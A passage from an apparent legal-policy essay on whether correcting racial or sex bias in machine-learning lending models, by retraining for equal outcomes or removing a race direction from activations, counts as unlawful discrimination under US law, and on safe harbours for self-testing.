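In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) tested this claim on photographs of celebrities. In one task, a network learned to predict whether people had labelled a face attractive, while the penalty pushed it to give that label to men and women at equal rates. As the penalty grew, a simple classifier predicted sex from the network's last layer more accurately, reaching 98%. In 71 of the 72 pairs of tasks and attributes tested, the attribute tended to be easier to predict when the penalty was stronger. The networks seemed to equalise outcomes by telling the groups apart and treating them differently.

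To check this, Lohaus and colleagues trained a second network with two outputs, a prediction $f(x)$ and an estimate of the person's sex $g(x)$, and combined them:

$$F(x) = f(x) + a_1 g(x) + a_2$$

With suitable constants, this openly sex-based formula matched the penalised network's decisions about as well as a retrained copy of that network did. The researchers then replaced each person's $g(x)$ with a typical value for the other sex. This changed about 30% of decisions in the strictest versions, while retraining with a different random start changed roughly 7%. In a task where the penalty had narrowed the gap only from 15 points to 10, few decisions changed, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion.

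The legal appendix to *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* concludes that methods that adjust a model's scores by race or sex are probably unlawful in a wide range of American settings. A 1991 amendment to Title VII forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests, even to help a disadvantaged group, and adding points to one group's scores has the same effect as lowering its cut-off. The appendix allows for one narrow defence. If the original model learned from biased records, two people with the same score may not be similarly situated, so treating them differently may not be discrimination.

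The legal conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment supports, because the researchers altered the formula that imitated the network, not the network itself, and two systems can reach the same decisions in different ways. Steering or removal inside the penalised network would be a more direct test. Still, if the lender in Case A retrains its model until approval rates match, the result is a good reason not to assume that race no longer matters. The new model might rely on race more than the old one did, but in the opposite direction.

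### Adjusting scores and removing information

Instead of retraining the model, the lender could move every letter to the midpoint along the race direction. This edit almost closed the gaps in experiments on hiring models. Lohaus and colleagues don't expect their finding to apply to methods that remove group information from a network's activity, at least in its final layer.

Removal and score adjustment are mathematically closer than they sound. If the approval score changes by $c$ for each unit along the direction $v$, and the midpoint is $b$, then in a linear model removal changes an applicant's score by

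$$-c\,(h \cdot v - b)$$

Suppose the score falls by 0.5 per unit and the midpoint is 1.8. A letter at 2.0, typical of Black applicants, gains 0.1, and a letter at 1.5, typical of white applicants, loses 0.15. This adjustment is also based on inferred race and has the same form as the openly sex-based formula.

The two corrections differ in the size of the adjustment. Removal cancels exactly the weight the model gave the direction, so two letters that differ only along that direction get the same score. An adjustment for equal outcomes uses whatever weight closes the gap. In Case C, removing the direction changes nothing, so to equalise approval rates the lender would have to add points to letters that seem to come from Black applicants. If the model wasn't using race before, it would be afterwards. In Case A, removal stops the model from using race. A but-for test of the finished model would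 therefore count against the adjustment in Case C and in favour of the removal in Case A.

After removal in Case A, the approval rates are 29% and 28%. If the lender then adjusted scores to close the remaining one-point gap, it would give up its best argument, which is that it wanted the model to stop using race and did not aim for a particular racial balance.

### Whether removal is race-conscious

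Removal is race-conscious in the sense that someone has to collect examples by race, find the direction and decide to delete it because of its racial effects. In *Ricci*, the Court asked why the city had acted, and a white applicant in Case A would ask the same about the lender. The original model approved 300 white applicants and the edited one approves 290, so at least ten would lose their approval. An expert can identify them by running both versions. This would be much harder if the lender retrained the model instead, because retraining also changes some decisions by chance. The precision of the edit helps Black applicants prove causation, and it would also help the white applicants who lost their approval do so.

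In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) expect courts to treat most fairness methods as affirmative action. They compare separate loan cut-offs for each race with the University of Michigan's admissions system, which gave minority applicants 20 points out of 150 until the Supreme Court struck it down. They think methods that "zero out" race look more neutral but are still legally risky.

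Ho and Xiang also argue that such methods can make a model less accurate. Suppose minority students avoid optional computing courses because they feel unwelcome in them. The number of courses taken is then a weaker measure of those students' ability than of other students', and a hiring model that can't tell the groups apart will underrate good minority candidates. Ho and Xiang prefer corrections based on government-contracting cases, in which courts have allowed explicit racial adjustments matched to an institution's own past discrimination. *Big Data Affirmative Action* (Salib 2022) similarly defends corrections that rest on solid data and remedy particular instances of discrimination. Some corrections of this kind may still be lawful after *Callais*, but a disparity alone won't be enough to justify them.

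Pauline Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, thinks these scholars are wrong to assume that a correction discriminates and then look for a way to justify it. She argues that the law disfavors sorting individuals by race, but not every decision made with race in mind. The census collects racial data, and Justice Kennedy thought school boards could consider neighbourhood demographics when choosing where to build schools. Designing a model also involves many choices, and no single version is the correct one that a white applicant is entitled to. She accepts that some corrections are probably unlawful and that it is unclear whether a model may use race when making predictions.

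Her argument that no version is the correct one is weaker for removing a direction than for designing a new model, because the unedited model can be used to check who would have been approved. But the ten white applicants would have to claim a right to an advantage the model gave them because of their apparent race. Courts would also find it hard to hold that deleting a race direction is a racial classification if they hold that the direction itself isn't one, even when it causes Black applicants to be denied loans. They could distinguish the two by intent, since the deletion was deliberate and the direction's creation wasn't.

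Both articles came out before *Students for Fair Admissions*. Banks and colleagues note that Justice Alito argued in a 2024 dissent that even a race-neutral admissions policy can be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change a school's racial makeup. He was dissenting from the Court's decision not to hear the case, so his view isn't the law. Pauline Kim is more persuasive on removal, and Ho and Xiang are more persuasive on adjusting scores by group, but a lender can't be confident that the current Court would distinguish between the two practices.

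| Option in Case A | Risk from applicants the model disadvantaged | Risk from other applicants | Ways to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model | High for later denials, because the lender knows their cause | No new risk | Resolve any real doubt about the audit quickly |
| Replace it | Low if the new model doesn't rely on race | Moderate if the lender chose it for its racial results | Choose for accuracy and lack of reliance on race, before use |
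| Retrain for equal approval rates | Low if the gap closes | High, because the new model may favour one group | Correct faulty data instead, and repeat the internal test |
| Remove the race direction | Low if removal is complete | Moderate, because experts can identify who loses | Apply it to everyone, from a set date |

The lender should avoid withdrawing loans it has already approved, because withdrawing them would look too much like New Haven's decision. It could run the edited model on every denied letter, whatever the applicant's race, and offer a loan to anyone the model now approves. New Haven had a fixed number of promotions, but a lender can often make extra loans without withdrawing others.

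### Reasons not to test

A lender that never tests its model avoids this dilemma, because it has neither a damaging report nor a correction to defend. Ho and Xiang call ignoring the problem "the worst approach of all" and worry that legal risk encourages it. Pauline Kim similarly argues that developers may stop looking for bias if the law presumes that every correction is discrimination.

A lender gains only limited protection by not testing its model. Ignorance is not a defense to a disparate-impact claim, and outsiders can test the model by swapping applicants' names without the lender's help. Privilege can also keep some internal audits out of court, which makes testing less risky. In Europe, lenders have less incentive to avoid testing, since they may be liable for direct discrimination whether or not they test.

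Legislators could require testing. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* counted 44 American bills from 2022 to 2024 that aimed to reduce AI bias, and about 82% regulated outputs, typically through tests or audits. But some of them included little guidance on what a company should do with a bad result. A company that must test but doesn't know whether it may lawfully correct its model has a strong incentive to choose a test that finds nothing.

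### Protection for companies that test

Ho and Xiang mention a safe harbour that the federal housing department proposed for algorithms that don't use protected attributes as inputs. That was the wrong criterion, because all three lenders withhold race from their models, and even the lender in Case A might have qualified.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has a more useful provision, a privilege for self-tests. Applicants and regulators generally can't obtain the results of a lender's voluntary test if the lender takes appropriate corrective action whenever the test shows that a violation probably occurred. The lender loses the privilege if it uses the results in its own defence. The test must also produce information that isn't available from loan files. Steering or swapping names on invented letters would probably qualify. A removal test on real applicants' letters is better evidence of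 how the lender treats people, but it is less certain to qualify because a court might see it as an analysis of existing files.

Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, gave a defence to companies that discover and cure a violation through their own testing or review, provided they also follow a recognised framework for managing AI risks. Massachusetts gives a similar defence against equal pay claims to employers that have reviewed their pay in good faith within the past three years and made reasonable progress in closing the gaps they found. The defence is complete if the review was thorough enough; otherwise, the employer avoids only the extra damages.

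The Massachusetts approach would suit concept-sensitivity tests because it gives more protection for better testing. A lender that built a race direction from a few poor examples and found nothing would get little protection. For a full defence, a lender might have to show that its test detects a known bias in an altered copy of the model, also run an output test, and correct any reliance on race that it finds.

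Such a defence would protect the lender from claims by applicants its model had harmed, but a state couldn't block a white applicant's federal claim over the correction. Congress could block that claim by stating in the lending statutes that removing a model's reliance on race is not disparate treatment. The current Supreme Court might still object if the provision also covered adjusting scores by group.
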